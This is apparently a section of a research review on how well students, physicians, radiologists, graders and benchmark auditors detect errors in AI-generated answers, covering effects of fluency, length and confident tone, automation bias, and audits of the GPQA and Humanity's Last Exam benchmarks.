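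The difference probably has more to do with the material than with the people. A programmer who called a program wrong had to supply an input on which it failed, and one such input is enough to prove the error. The clinicians had no equivalent test and could only weigh one set of medical sources against another, after the model had already given them a plausible way to read the evidence.

### What physics students need to know to spot an error

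Students vary widely in what they know, so studying them can show how the ability to spot errors depends on knowledge. In *How do physics students evaluate artificial intelligence responses on comprehension questions?*, Dahlkemper, Lahme and Klein (2023) surveyed 102 students at the University of Göttingen in February 2023 and analysed 97 of the responses. Most of the students were in their first semester. For each of three mechanics questions, they read four answers that were all presented as ChatGPT's. The researchers had actually written one of the four, a correct sample solution. The other three came from GPT-3.5, the model then behind ChatGPT, and were all wrong, incomplete or misleading.

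The easiest question asked which reaches the bottom of a slope first, a solid cylinder or a hollow one of the same mass and radius. The solid one does, because its mass lies closer to the axis and less of its energy goes into spinning. One of ChatGPT's answers was the hollow cylinder. Another gave the solid one but wrongly stated that it has the higher moment of inertia (resistance to a change in rotation). Most of the students had worked through this question a few weeks earlier. The students gave the sample solution an average of 4.03 out of 5 for scientific accuracy, and the published averages imply about 2.1 for ChatGPT's answers.

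The hardest question was why scraps of paper at the bottom of a glass of water collect in the middle after someone stirs the water and removes the spoon. Friction slows the water near the bottom, which sets up a second, weaker circulation that carries the scraps inwards along the bottom. One of ChatGPT's answers attributed the effect to a "natural balancing of the currents", which explains nothing. Students rated it almost as highly as the sample solution. Dahlkemper and colleagues call the two ratings equal in their abstract, but their detailed results show a small, statistically significant advantage for the sample solution. They think the vague answer did well because it contained no false statement and appeared to address the question.

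Before reading the answers, students estimated how many points out of six they would earn on each question in an exam. On the two easier questions, students who expected more points saw a bigger difference in accuracy between the sample solution and ChatGPT's answers. Their estimates accounted for 14% and 11% of the variation in that difference. On the hardest question, the estimates were unrelated to it. Few students had met the phenomenon before, so even confident students probably had little to compare the answers with. A good general grounding in mechanics may therefore not help much with an unfamiliar effect.

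In a pilot, three to ten physics faculty members had rated the answers to each question. They generally rated ChatGPT's answers lower than the students did, and the sample solutions higher. Even so, each of the three sample solutions was judged unsuitable by one expert. One had noticed a missing condition, which the researchers then added. Another gave no reason, and the third admitted rushing and probably misreading the question. There were too few experts to show much about how often physicists reject sound answers, but the pilot shows that they can do so for reasons unrelated to physics.

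Students who rated an answer's language highly also tended to rate it as more accurate, with correlations between 0.45 and 0.60. Good prose may have misled them, or students who spotted a mistake may have lowered all their ratings of that answer.

The survey tested quick judgments. Students were told to go by their first impression, and the first-semester group took an average of 14 minutes to rate all twelve answers. Students also had a clue that a ChatGPT user normally wouldn't, because they saw four answers that contradicted one another and so couldn't all be right.

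Krupp, Steinert and colleagues (2024), in *Unreflected Acceptance*, gave students of physics and other technical subjects 30 minutes to solve four problems from the International Physics Olympiad, a contest for secondary-school pupils. The 27 students who could use ChatGPT (GPT-3.5) as they liked averaged 1.04 points out of 12, and the 12 who could use Google averaged 1.83. Both averages are very low, probably because the problems were too hard, as the researchers concede. They also recruited the two groups separately, and nine of the 12 Google users took part online. The difference in scores is therefore weak evidence that ChatGPT made anyone worse at physics.

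The ratings of individual answers are more useful. Students rated 165 of ChatGPT's answers as they worked, calling 47% good, 29% neutral and 24% bad. Two physicists judged only about 22% of ChatGPT's answers correct. Krupp and colleagues report a "false-positive rate" of 57%, which they describe as the share of all answers that students believed and the physicists rejected. That share can't be 57%, because students rated only 47% of the answers good.

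The figure makes more sense as the residual error, meaning the share of "good" answers that were wrong. If the physicists' 22% also holds for the answers that students rated, students called roughly a third of the wrong answers good, at most 31% bad, and the rest neutral. The hit rate was therefore at most 31% if only a "bad" rating counts as catching the error, and about two thirds if a neutral rating counts too. A neutral rating could mean that the student doubted the answer or just found it unhelpful.

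Among the ChatGPT users, those who did better on a short physics test beforehand also scored higher on the problems (rank correlation 0.37). This doesn't show that they were better at spotting ChatGPT's errors, because students who know more physics also solve more problems unaided. The users' own opinion of their physics knowledge did not predict their scores, which is a reason for caution about the self-estimates in the Göttingen survey. Time pressure may have made checking less likely. One participant described handing more of the work to ChatGPT as the half hour ran out.

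Both studies are now mainly of historical interest as tests of AI. Current models would probably answer the Göttingen questions correctly, so a student who relied on them would do well. The finding that the Göttingen students had the most trouble with topics they didn't know well is likely to last longer, because it concerns the readers. As models improve, a larger share of the remaining errors will be on topics the reader doesn't know well.

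### Doctors who act on false claims

Ratings on a five-point scale don't show what a reader would do with an answer. In an experiment published in the Journal of Medical Internet Research, doctors had to decide whether they would act on what they read. *ER Doctors Would Act on Fake AI Abstracts* (Yesil, 2026) summarises the design and results. Twenty physicians in emergency medicine and trauma surgery, from four German hospitals, each read four medical abstracts written by OpenAI's GPT-5 in its "Thinking" mode. Half made accurate claims, and half made deliberately false ones with a plausible explanation.

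| | Would act on it | Would not act on it | Total |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| True abstracts | 31 | 9 | 40 |
| False abstracts | 23 | 17 | 40 |
| Total | 54 | 26 | 80 |

If declining to act on an abstract counts as rejecting its claim, doctors rejected 43% of the false abstracts (the hit rate, 17 of 40) and 23% of the true ones (the false alarm rate, 9 of 40). Of the 54 abstracts they would have acted on, 23 were false, a residual error of 43%. The AUC is 0.60, not far above the 0.50 expected from guessing. Doctors were 1.35 times as likely to act on a true abstract as on a false one, but the 95% confidence interval runs from 0.98 to 1.85, so the result is consistent with doctors having no ability to tell them apart.

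In ordinary reading, presumably far fewer than half of all abstracts are false, so a much smaller share of the abstracts doctors acted on would be false. If one in ten were false and doctors behaved in the same way, that share would be about 7.6%, only a modest improvement on the 10% they would get by acting on every abstract.

A doctor may also believe a finding but want more evidence before treating anyone differently, which may explain some of the nine refusals to act on true abstracts. But the doctors rated the abstracts for accuracy as well, and there too the true ones scored only slightly higher (3.15) than the false ones (2.88), a difference that could easily be due to chance.

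Yesil blames polished writing for the doctors' mistakes. The experiment can't establish this, because the same model wrote every abstract and there were no badly written ones for comparison. Doctors did rate structure higher in the abstracts they would act on, but they may have done so because they already believed the claim.

*Can Physicians Still Verify AI?* (Ashoo, 2026) describes a September 2026 study in *npj Digital Medicine* in which junior clinicians caught only 15.8% of the false statements in medical information from OpenAI's GPT-4o. About 13% of them caught none, and they did no better when the consequences for the simulated patient were more serious. The 15.8% is lower than the German doctors' 43%, perhaps partly because the studies counted different things. German doctors were counted as catching an error if they declined to act for any reason, even a mistaken one, whereas the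 junior clinicians had to recognise the false statements.

*Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* measured how wrong advice affects diagnosis. According to NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong*, 44 physicians who had completed a 20-hour course on AI worked through six fictitious cases and could consult GPT-4o. One group received error-free suggestions, while the researchers planted clinically significant errors in some of the other group's suggestions. About 70% of participants in both groups consulted the model.

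Ashoo reports average scores of 76% for the group shown planted errors and 90% for the other group. The newsletter AI-Rx reports 73.3% and 84.9%, and says the errors affected three of the six cases. If the two groups did equally well on the other three cases, the gap on the affected cases was about twice the overall gap.

The gap doesn't necessarily mean that the physicians believed the wrong suggestions. Because the comparison group had correct suggestions, a physician who recognised and ignored every planted error would still have been at a disadvantage. Adding a third group with no AI would separate the effect of misleading advice from the effect of losing good advice.

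Experience offers some protection against wrong advice. The review *Augmentation or erosion?* describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists assigned 50 mammograms to standard diagnostic categories. Each image came with a suggested category, supposedly from a new AI system. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to build trust, and 12 of the other 40 were wrong. Inexperienced radiologists rated 80% of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was correct and 20% when it was wrong. For very experienced radiologists, the figures were 82% and 46%.

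The most experienced radiologists did more than twice as well as the least experienced when the advice was wrong, although the two groups were almost equal when it was correct. Even the most experienced misjudged more than half of the images with a wrong suggestion. The suggestion was only a category with no rationale, so well-written prose can't explain the effect. Some deference to a system that has been right so far seems enough to cause it.

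### The missing experiment with working scientists

We found no experiment from 2025 or 2026 that tests working physicists, chemists or biologists on AI-generated answers with known errors, though one may exist. The closest is Martin-Boyle and colleagues' study of NASA scientists, which used the model's own mistakes and did not count those the scientists missed.

Doctors and students are imperfect substitutes for scientists. A physicist who doubts a formula can often derive it again or test it on a simple case, somewhat as a programmer can run a program. A biologist who reads that one protein binds to another may be able to check the claim only against the literature, much like the clinicians with their exam questions. Scientists might therefore do as well as the programmers on some questions and no better than the clinicians on others, depending on how easily they can test the claim and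 whether they take the time.

*FindTheFlaws*, by Recchia and colleagues, already provides much of the material for a proper test. It includes 191 questions from GPQA, a collection of difficult multiple-choice questions in biology, chemistry and physics. Each question comes with a correct explanation and a flawed one in support of a wrong answer, and the researchers recorded the step where the first error occurs. GPT-4 drafted the flawed explanations, and a team of 20 experts, 17 of them with relevant doctorates, edited most of the drafts to make the errors harder to see.

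An experimenter could show each scientist a randomly chosen version of each explanation, without revealing how many were flawed, and ask for a confidence rating and the location of any error. The responses would yield a hit rate, a false alarm rate and an AUC. But the errors might be too easy for specialists to spot, because the experts were instructed to deceive people with limited training in these sciences.

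## Experiments on fluency, length and a confident tone

Yesil blamed polished writing for German doctors' belief in false abstracts, but the doctors saw no badly written abstracts for comparison. Measuring the effect of style requires changing the writing without changing whether the answer is true. Several experiments do this at least in part, mostly with non-specialist readers.

### Why good writing used to be a clue

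Readers had some reason to trust well-written text, because an author who takes care over sentences has often taken care over the facts too, and it is hard to write smoothly about a subject one doesn't understand.

Suppose that half of all human answers on some subject are right, and that 80% of the right ones and 40% of the wrong ones are well written. Out of 200 answers, 80 right ones and 40 wrong ones are then well written, so a reader can be 67% sure of a well-written answer. A language model writes almost everything well. If half of its answers are also right, and 95% of both the right and the wrong ones are well written, a reader should be 50% sure of a well-written answer. A reader who trusts good writing as much as before will still be 67% sure.

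Mathijs De Vaan of the University of California, Berkeley, and colleagues found signs of this change in scientific manuscripts. According to AIChE's *LLMs Enable Scientists to Publish Faster, but Quality Is a Question*, they had a language model rewrite abstracts posted online before ChatGPT's release in November 2022. They then used differences in word use between the two versions to estimate whether AI had helped write later papers. By the end of 2024, it had helped with about 30%.

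The researchers then compared the complexity of each paper's language with whether a peer-reviewed journal eventually published it. Before language models, the papers with the most complex language were the most likely to be published. The article from AIChE first reports that this relationship reverses when AI does the writing, and later that it disappeared once language models arrived. Both could be true if complex language is associated with rejection among AI-assisted papers and with acceptance among the rest, since the two patterns may cancel out across all papers.

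De Vaan worries that AI can make weak science look good to editors and reviewers. However, the study measured quality by whether a paper was published, which depends on reviewers. If polished AI-assisted papers were published less often, reviewers must have rejected many of them despite the polish, unless the authors never submitted them. Reviewers may have seen the weak science or come to distrust prose that sounds like AI. Complexity also differs from fluency, since long words and dense sentences can make a text harder to read.

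### What readers can tell from an explanation

Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024), in *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, measured how well people can judge an answer from the way a model explains it. They recruited 301 people online in the United States, most without specialist knowledge of the topics. In the first experiment, 122 of them read 40 questions each, with a model's answer and explanation, and estimated the probability that each answer was right.

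The researchers compared these estimates with the model's own confidence. For multiple-choice questions, they measured this as the probability the model assigned to the option it chose. For trivia questions, they asked the model whether the answer it had given was true and recorded the probability it assigned to "true". Participants never saw these numbers.

| Model and type of question | Share of answers that were right | Readers' AUC | AUC of the model's own confidence |
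| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-3.5, multiple choice | 55% | 0.59 | 0.75 |
| PaLM 2, multiple choice | 50% | 0.60 | 0.75 |
| GPT-4o mini, trivia | 63% | 0.59 | 0.78 |

The reviewer in the earlier example of 100 answers, who rejected 60% of the wrong ones, also had an AUC of 0.75. If the reviewer had rejected only 30% of the wrong answers, the AUC would have been 0.60. The models' probabilities therefore contained a good deal of information about which answers were wrong, but readers received very little of it.

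The way the multiple-choice explanations were produced helps account for the gap. The researchers first recorded the option to which the model gave the highest probability, then asked it to explain that option. A model that gave its top option a probability of 46% would still argue for it, and the explanation did not have to show how close the choice had been.

The participants had little besides the prose to judge by. When they answered the multiple-choice questions themselves, they chose the model's option 82% of the time. When they chose a different option, they were right 33% of the time and the model was right 39% of the time. Their AUC is therefore a fair estimate of how much a reader can learn from the prose alone. Domain experts can usually do better by checking the content, at least on topics they know well.

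### A confident tone and a longer answer

In their second experiment, Steyvers and colleagues had the models write nine versions of each answer. These combined three levels of expressed confidence (sure, somewhat sure or not sure) with a long explanation, a short one or none. Depending on the model, the median length was 64 to 115 words for the long explanations and 24 to 34 for the short ones. The versions without an explanation were about nine words long. Another 179 people took part, and each saw only one version of any question.

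Tone strongly affected readers' confidence. For all three models, readers were most confident in answers that began with "I am sure" and least confident in those that began with "I am not sure". The prompt determined these words regardless of the probability the model had assigned to its answer, so an unjustified "I am sure" also raised readers' confidence.

Asking GPT-3.5 for a particular tone could also change the scientific content of its explanations. For one question, it correctly answered that two carts that collide and stick together have the same velocity immediately afterward. But its short, confident explanation included the false claim that collisions conserve velocity rather than momentum. Its long, unsure explanation suggested that the carts might be moving in different directions, which is impossible if they are stuck together. The experiment tested only whether readers could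 judge the final answer, so a physicist who rejected the answer because of either statement would have scored lower.

Longer explanations also made readers more confident, but no better at telling right answers from wrong ones. Comparing long explanations with short ones gave a Bayes factor of 25, meaning the data are 25 times as likely if length affects confidence as if it doesn't. Readers' average AUC was 0.54 with long explanations and 0.57 with no explanation, and the data are about four times as likely if there is no real difference as if there is one. Both AUCs are lower than in the first experiment, probably because the expressions of confidence were unrelated to the models' real confidence and so misled readers.

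To estimate the effect of wording that matches the model's confidence, the researchers kept only the ratings in which the two happened to match. In this subset, readers' AUC was higher than with ordinary explanations for all three models. Readers' own answers to the multiple-choice questions did not improve, presumably because knowing that an answer is doubtful doesn't tell them which one is right. A domain expert might benefit more, since they could use the warning to decide what to check. But matched wording can't expose an error that the model rates as probably right. At an AUC of 0.75, if one right and one wrong answer are picked at random, the model gives the wrong one the higher probability about a quarter of the time.

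These readers saw explanations of at most about a hundred words, from models that are now old. The answers a scientist gets today may run to several pages. A longer derivation gives a specialist more steps to check, and so more chances to find the mistake, but it also takes more time and may discourage checking at all. The experiment can't show which effect would be larger, because most of its readers couldn't check the steps.

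A smaller experiment suggests that the relationship between answer length and error detection may not be linear. In *Not Too Short, Not Too Long*, Friedman, Wang and colleagues (2026) had 24 professionals from fields such as finance, healthcare and technology judge 15 answers to questions from a critical-thinking test. GPT-5 wrote the answers, and the researchers planted errors in seven of them by changing the conclusion and leaving the reasoning intact. They sorted the answers into three groups by length. The table shows the estimates from their statistical model, with 95% confidence intervals in brackets.

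| | Short answers | Medium answers | Long answers |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Wrong answers rejected (hit rate) | 25% (13–42%) | 54% (36–71%) | 31% (17–49%) |
| Right answers accepted | 72% (53–85%) | 81% (72–88%) | 80% (54–93%) |

Medium-length wrong answers misled participants least, as the researchers had predicted, but the evidence for an ideal length is weak. The intervals overlap, and there were only seven wrong answers, two or three of each length. Each question also seems to have had an answer of only one length, so the medium-length answers may just have contained the most obvious mistakes. The longest answer was only 150 words.

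The low hit rates are more surprising than the differences between them. Participants could have caught these errors without specialist knowledge by noticing that the conclusion did not follow from the reasoning above it. Yet they accepted about half of the wrong answers of medium length and about 70% or more of those of other lengths. They accepted short wrong answers about as often as short right ones. Some may have skimmed the reasoning, and others may have misunderstood the test, which uses words like "assumption" in a strict sense.

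### Explanations that make any answer more believable

An explanation that helps readers judge an answer should lead them to accept more right answers and fewer wrong ones, while one that only persuades them should lead them to accept more of both. *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations* (Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati, 2026) tested this with physics, chemistry and mathematics problems from the entrance exam for India's leading engineering institutes. The participants were high-school graduates, who knew enough science to follow an explanation but probably could not solve the problems themselves.

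Each participant judged eight answers from DeepSeek R1, an open Chinese model. Four of the answers were right and four were wrong, and each correct judgment earned a bonus of 25 cents. The researchers assigned 25 people to each of five groups. One group saw only the answer. The others also saw one of the following:

- the model's full reasoning, which is the text it generates before answering;
- a summary of that reasoning;
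- an explanation, written afterwards, that argued for the answer;
- an explanation that argued both for and against it.

The rates below follow from the shares of right and wrong answers that each group accepted.

| What participants saw with the answer | Hit rate | False alarm rate | Residual error |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Nothing | 46% | 40% | 47% |
| Full reasoning | 46% | 25% | 42% |
| Summary of the reasoning | 49% | 34% | 44% |
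| Argument for the answer | 42% | 26% | 44% |
| Arguments for and against | 53% | 32% | 41% |

Palod and colleagues conclude that the model's reasoning and one-sided explanations increase "false trust", their term for residual error. Their figures don't support this, because residual error was highest in the group that saw no explanation. They attribute that result to the participants' limited knowledge, but participants in the other groups had the same limitation.

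The one-sided argument was the only addition that raised acceptance of wrong answers, from 54% to 58%. With about 100 judgments of wrong answers in each group, that difference could easily be due to chance. Acceptance of right answers rose much more, from 60% to 74%. The AUC was about 0.53 without an explanation and between 0.57 and 0.61 with one, close to the values for the American readers. Explanations may have helped a little, mainly by reassuring people about right answers.

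Arguments on both sides gave the best hit rate and the lowest residual error. This result is promising but uncertain, since acceptance of wrong answers fell by only about seven percentage points, which could be due to chance.

Participants called the one-sided argument helpful 83% of the time and the full reasoning only 57% of the time. When they found the full reasoning helpful, they accepted 87% of the answers and judged 56% of those answers correctly. When they found it unhelpful, they accepted only 36% and judged 67% correctly, because most of those answers were wrong.

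Raw reasoning may therefore keep some of the link between clumsy writing and error. When a model has trouble with a problem, its reasoning may be muddled, and a reader who dislikes that reasoning has reason to doubt the answer. The polished argument seems to have removed this clue, since participants who found it unhelpful were right only half the time. But that comparison involves few judgments, because participants rarely called the polished argument unhelpful.

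### Fluent and wrong compared with curt and right

In 2026, communication scientists at Radboud University in the Netherlands tested fluent and curt versions of a chatbot, each with and without hallucinations (invented or false information). Participants first had to pass a knowledge quiz. According to Radboud University's *ChatGPT and other AI chatbots*, users rated a fluent chatbot that gave incorrect information as highly as a curt one that gave correct answers.

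Accuracy may still have affected the ratings. Suppose that being fluent adds f points to a chatbot's rating, being right adds t points, and the two effects simply add up. The fluent, wrong chatbot then gets the basic rating plus f, and the curt, right one gets the basic rating plus t. Equal ratings mean that f and t are equal, so fluency was worth about as much to these readers as being right. They may have marked the fluent chatbot down for its errors and marked it up by the same amount for its pleasant style.

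Readers who have passed a quiz are more relevant to the question of expertise than readers who know nothing about the subject. If the quiz covered the facts that the chatbot got wrong, ignorance can't fully explain the high ratings. But someone can recognise a false claim and still give the chatbot a good overall rating. The same may happen when scientists give an answer a single mark for both accuracy and clarity.

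McVerry (2026) reports in *Chatty chatbots can mislead users, but verification tools help, researchers find* that a conversational manner can also increase trust. Maggie Liao of the University of Georgia and S. Shyam Sundar of Penn State found that people trusted a more conversational chatbot more, even when its information was "ridiculously wrong". They attribute this to conversation weakening people's usual expectation that machines lack intuition and a human touch. Sundar adds that an answer to a person's exact question seems tailored to them.

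A reply can be friendly or confident without being both, so the Penn State result and the effect of "I am sure" probably have different causes. Commercial chatbots are often both friendly and confident, partly because their developers train them on human approval. In everyday use, it would be hard to tell which quality had persuaded a reader.

### Does expertise protect against style?

Knowing the answer to a question seems to help people judge a model's answer to it. In the experiment by Palod and colleagues, participants said before seeing each answer whether they knew the solution, might be able to work it out, or could not solve the problem. Those who said they knew the solution judged the model's answer correctly 62% to 80% of the time, depending on the group, compared with 47% to 59% for those who said they could not solve the problem.

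Two experiments from before chatbots were common tested whether wider training also protects readers. In 2008, Deena Weisberg and colleagues gave people short explanations of psychological findings, some good and others that only restated the finding. The researchers added a reference to the brain that was irrelevant to the argument to half of the explanations.

People with no training in neuroscience and students on an introductory neuroscience course found the explanations more satisfying when they included neuroscience language, especially the bad explanations. This language did not improve the 48 neuroscience experts' opinion of the bad explanations, and it lowered their opinion of the good ones. Most of these experts were graduate students, so resistance to this effect seems to develop fairly early in a research career, though later than a first course.

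The added words about the brain also made the explanations longer, which alone could have raised the ratings. In 2015, Weisberg and colleagues tested this with 322 people and found that length and mentions of the brain each independently made explanations more satisfying. The length result agrees with the effect of length on confidence in AI answers, although finding an explanation satisfying is different from believing it.

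Kimmo Eriksson's experiment, published in 2012, gives a more mixed picture of expertise. In it, 200 people with postgraduate degrees and experience of reading research rated the quality of the research in two published abstracts, one from evolutionary anthropology and one from sociology. Eriksson had added a sentence from an unrelated paper to one of the abstracts, and it contained an equation that made no sense there.

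Participants tended to give a higher rating to the abstract with the equation. The effect appeared among graduates in the humanities, social sciences and other fields, but not among those with degrees in mathematics, science, technology or medicine. The social scientists presumably knew more about the subject of the abstracts than the engineers did, so subject knowledge can't explain the difference. The engineers and scientists were more used to equations, and may have seen that this one was meaningless or just not have been impressed by it.

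In both experiments, the people who resisted the irrelevant material were familiar with that kind of material. A neuroscientist can tell that a mention of the frontal lobes explains nothing, and a mathematician can tell that an equation is unrelated to the text around it. The same would probably be true of an AI-generated answer padded with irrelevant technical terms. A biochemist would recognize that the added biochemistry was irrelevant, but might be more impressed by a paragraph of quantum mechanics added to the same answer.

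Fluency is harder to discount in this way, because it contains no claim that a specialist can recognise as irrelevant. A physicist has no special training in ignoring good prose. Physicists have the advantage of being able to check the content, but this helps only if the writing hasn't already made checking seem unnecessary. Some indirect evidence suggests that length impresses researchers less than the general public, since it influenced their votes in SciArena less than it influenced those of general users.

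A direct test would use a polished and a clumsy version of the same wrong derivation, with identical steps and the same sign error. If specialists caught the error equally often in both versions, style would not explain the errors they miss. The test would also need correct derivations in both styles, to show whether polish makes specialists worse at spotting errors or just more trusting of every answer.

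### Graders who may have liked the style

When trained graders give AI answers higher marks than human ones, it can be hard to tell whether they are responding to polish or the answers are better, as a chemistry course at the University of Pennsylvania shows. In *Large Language Models for Education*, Perez, Shimogawa and colleagues (2025) describe a system they built, ChemTAsk, which used GPT-4 Turbo and the course materials to answer graduate students' questions about biological chemistry. After the course, five current and former graduate students with teaching experience wrote their own answers to 50 of the questions.

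Other graduate students with experience in the field then graded both sets on five criteria, without knowing who or what had written each answer. ChemTAsk scored higher for understanding what the student wanted to know (4.5 out of 5, against 4.2 for the teaching assistants) and for overall correctness (4.7 against 4.5). The differences on the other three criteria were not statistically significant.

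Perez and colleagues suspect that the graders were biased. ChemTAsk used a lot of headings, lists and other formatting, so its answers may have looked better organised and more authoritative. This style also made the answers recognisable, despite the attempt to hide their source, and the researchers think that some graders who disliked AI may have marked them down.

As evidence, they point out that the graders agreed less about ChemTAsk's answers than about the teaching assistants'. Different tastes in style could explain this, but so could the statistic they used, Krippendorff's alpha, which compares the disagreement between graders with the disagreement expected by chance. If nearly all the marks are 4 or 5, little disagreement is expected by chance, so a few one-point differences can make agreement look poor. ChemTAsk's marks for correctness were close to the maximum, so this could account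 for part of the difference in agreement.

Some of ChemTAsk's answers were also probably better. For a final exam question on how to study bacteria's response to DNA damage, ChemTAsk outlined an experiment that combined gene editing with fluorescence microscopy, and the graders gave it their highest score. The teaching assistant could not produce a reasonable answer in the time available. ChemTAsk also did better on a question about redesigning a protein and a drug-like molecule to fit each other, a topic that a specialist in another part of the field might have to look up.

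The graders sometimes preferred a teaching assistant's answer to ChemTAsk's. They did so when ChemTAsk retrieved an unhelpful document for a question about sensors outside the cell and explained unrelated concepts, and when a teaching assistant gave a more specific reply about fluorescent probes. Good formatting didn't hide an answer to the wrong question. Whether it hid smaller errors is unknown, because the graders gave marks without listing mistakes.

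The students who used ChemTAsk generally thought its answers were correct, but later grading found errors. Perez and colleagues infer that students could not always recognise these errors. The researchers observed few mistakes beyond obvious misreadings of a question, and suggest that any wrong details may have been subtle. If so, the graders may have missed some too.

Future studies could reduce the problem by telling the model what tone to use, as Perez and colleagues propose. Researchers could also have an editor give the human answers the same headings and lists as the model's. If the chemistry stayed the same but the teaching assistants then gave higher marks for correctness, the increase would measure the effect of presentation.

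Law professors have also preferred AI answers to human ones, and the same two explanations are possible. The case for bias may be weaker in law than in chemistry, because a clear and well-organised argument is part of what makes a legal answer good. A law professor may be right to prefer the better-organised of two sound answers, but a chemist who rates an answer as more correct because of its tidy layout has made a mistake.

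## Audits of answers that expert reviewers had approved

The hardest benchmarks for language models have an answer key and usually a rationale for each answer, and experts read both before the questions are published. Other specialists who later recheck the questions find errors that the first reviewers approved. These errors were accidental, unlike those planted in journal manuscripts. People wrote most of the answers and rationales, so the audits show the limits of expert checking but not how AI-generated prose affects it.

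An audit of approved answers estimates what share of them are wrong. It can't show what share of all wrong answers the reviewers caught, because that also requires knowing how many they rejected. Auditors also make mistakes and often disagree with each other.

### GPQA and its validators

Experts who had or were studying for a doctorate wrote GPQA's multiple-choice science questions and explained each correct answer. A second expert in the same field tried to answer each question and gave feedback, which the writer could use to revise the question. A third expert tried the revised version, and then three people with expertise in other fields tried it with web access. David Rein and colleagues, who created GPQA, found that these skilled non-experts scored 34%, compared with 25% for guessing, although they spent an average of more than 35 minutes on each question.

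GPQA's expert validators agreed with the answer key 65% of the time. The other 35% includes faulty questions and validators' mistakes. GPQA's creators read all the responses and found that in a quarter of the disagreements, the validator had admitted or described a mistake of their own. Counting those cases as agreement raises the figure to 74%. One of the creators has said that up to about a third of the questions collected may contain mistakes, or up to 26% after this adjustment.

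The adjustment assumes that validators who conceded were right to do so, but an expert who has just got a question wrong and then reads a sensible explanation may concede too easily. One validator blamed their wrong answer to a quantum computing question on a careless mistake and praised the question, without mentioning an error in its wording. The next validator pointed out that the question attributed Kraus operators to a quantum state, when they describe a process that acts on the state. The error stayed in because the only round of revision had already taken place. It was probably harmless, since a physicist could still work out which option was correct.

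Most published scores use GPQA Diamond, a subset of 198 questions. A question qualified only if both expert validators chose the key's answer, or if one chose it and the other made a clear mistake. The creator quoted above thinks few Diamond questions are wrong, but calls this an intuition.

The number of wrong answer keys that pass expert review depends on whether experts share misconceptions. Suppose that 200 of 1,000 questions have a wrong key, and that two validators independently choose the key's answer on 80% of the sound questions and 10% of the faulty ones. Both agree with the key on 512 sound questions and 2 faulty ones, so about 0.4% of the questions they approve have a wrong key. If half of all experts share the question writer's misconception, both validators agree with the key on 50 of the faulty questions, and the error rate rises to about 9%.

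Recchia and colleagues had new experts review the GPQA Diamond questions while preparing them for *FindTheFlaws*. They marked seven of the 198 questions (3.5%) as unreliable because their experts disagreed with the question writers. For several of the seven, one of GPQA's original validators had already expressed doubt. The true number may be higher, because the new experts were checking a worked solution and did not have to answer the question unaided. The experts were confident that 143 of the remaining 191 solutions had no problems, revised or rewrote 45, and declined to vouch for the other three.

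Statistics can also suggest which questions to recheck. *Auditing LLM Benchmarks with Item Response Theory* (2026) looks for questions on which stronger models tend to agree on an answer that differs from the key. It flags six of 165 Diamond questions, which weaker models answered almost at random. The key may be wrong, or a well-designed wrong option may have misled the stronger models. The paper doesn't try to determine which, because only specialists could.

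A benchmark can pass an audit and still contain errors. In *Fantastic Bugs and Where to Find Them in AI Benchmarks* (2025), an expert who was told which questions had suspicious response patterns found 16 invalid ones that an earlier revision had missed.

### Humanity's Last Exam

Humanity's Last Exam is a benchmark of 2,500 questions in mathematics, the sciences and the humanities. Its organisers wanted questions that leading models could not answer, so they tested each submission on several models before any reviewer saw it. *Humanity's Last Exam* (Phan, Gatti and colleagues, 2025) reports more than 70,000 attempts, from which about 13,000 questions went on to reviewers.

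Reviewers with graduate degrees then read the questions in two rounds. In the first, each question received one to three reviews, mainly to help its author improve it. In the second, organisers and reviewers chose the questions for the final exam. Reviewers did not have to verify a rationale if doing so would take more than five minutes. Many questions would take a specialist much longer to solve, so approval often meant only that the question was well formed and the answer looked plausible.

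FutureHouse, which builds AI agents for scientific research, later checked the text-only questions in chemistry and biology against published papers. According to The Decoder's *Nearly 29 percent of "Humanity's Last Exam" chemistry/biology answers are wrong*, it used AI and human reviewers and found that about 29% of the answers were incorrect or misleading. A conflict with the literature is good evidence of an error but not proof, since published papers can also be wrong. FutureHouse also had some interest in the result, because its agents search the literature.

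The organisers' own estimates are lower. Phan and colleagues estimate that experts disagree with the answer key on 15.4% of questions in the whole exam and about 18% of those in biology, chemistry and health. But the 18% figure rises to 25% if one dissenting reviewer is enough to count a question as disputed.

The number of reviewers matters because each can catch an error the others missed but can also object to a correct answer. Suppose that a reviewer catches 50% of errors and objects to 5% of correct answers. If three such reviewers work independently and one objection is enough to reject an answer, they catch 88% of errors and reject 14% of correct answers. If two of the three must object, they catch 50% of errors and reject fewer than 1% of correct answers. The same opinions about the same questions could therefore produce both the 18% and the 25% estimates.

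The largest audit comes from Alibaba, the Chinese company that makes the Qwen models. For *HLE-Verified*, Zhai, Wang and colleagues (2026) had outside experts judge the wording, answer and rationale of all 2,500 questions, while several models made eight attempts at each. Internal experts then accepted a question only if there was positive evidence that its wording and answer were sound. They accepted 668 questions (27%). Two independent teams proposed repairs to questions that seemed fixable, and internal experts chose or combined these repairs, producing 1,143 revised questions (46%). The other 689 (28%) remain uncertain.

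Many of the revised questions had a fault only in the rationale, and "uncertain" means that the auditors couldn't decide, so these figures don't mean that 73% of the answers were wrong.

The models' test scores give a better estimate of how many questions had their wording or answer revised by the auditors. On the revised text-only questions, the accuracy of OpenAI's GPT-5.2 rose by 38.0 percentage points after the revision. Across all text-only questions, it rose by 9.95 points. If accuracy on the unchanged questions stayed the same, the revised ones make up 9.95 / 38.0, or 26%, of the text-only questions. The same calculation gives 26% for four of the other six models in the results table, and 24% and 29% for the remaining two. Some revisions only clarified the wording or fixed notation, so the share of wrong answer keys is smaller than 26%, unless many of the uncertain questions also have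 wrong keys.

Errors were probably more common in biology. Among the biology and medicine questions that did not pass the first stage, the auditors judged 38% of the answers invalid. If these questions failed that stage as often as questions in general, about 28% of all biology and medicine answers were wrong, which is close to FutureHouse's figure. In physics, the auditors could confirm fewer than 30% of the answers to questions that did not pass, and left most of the rest undecided. A second group of specialists had more time but often could not tell whether a physics answer was right.

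Some of the mistakes were basic. One answer attributed a complete oculomotor palsy, a paralysis of the nerve that controls most eye movements, to damage in the reticular formation. The correct location is the midbrain, which contains the nerve's nucleus. A neurologist would probably notice this error immediately, and anyone else could check it within five minutes.

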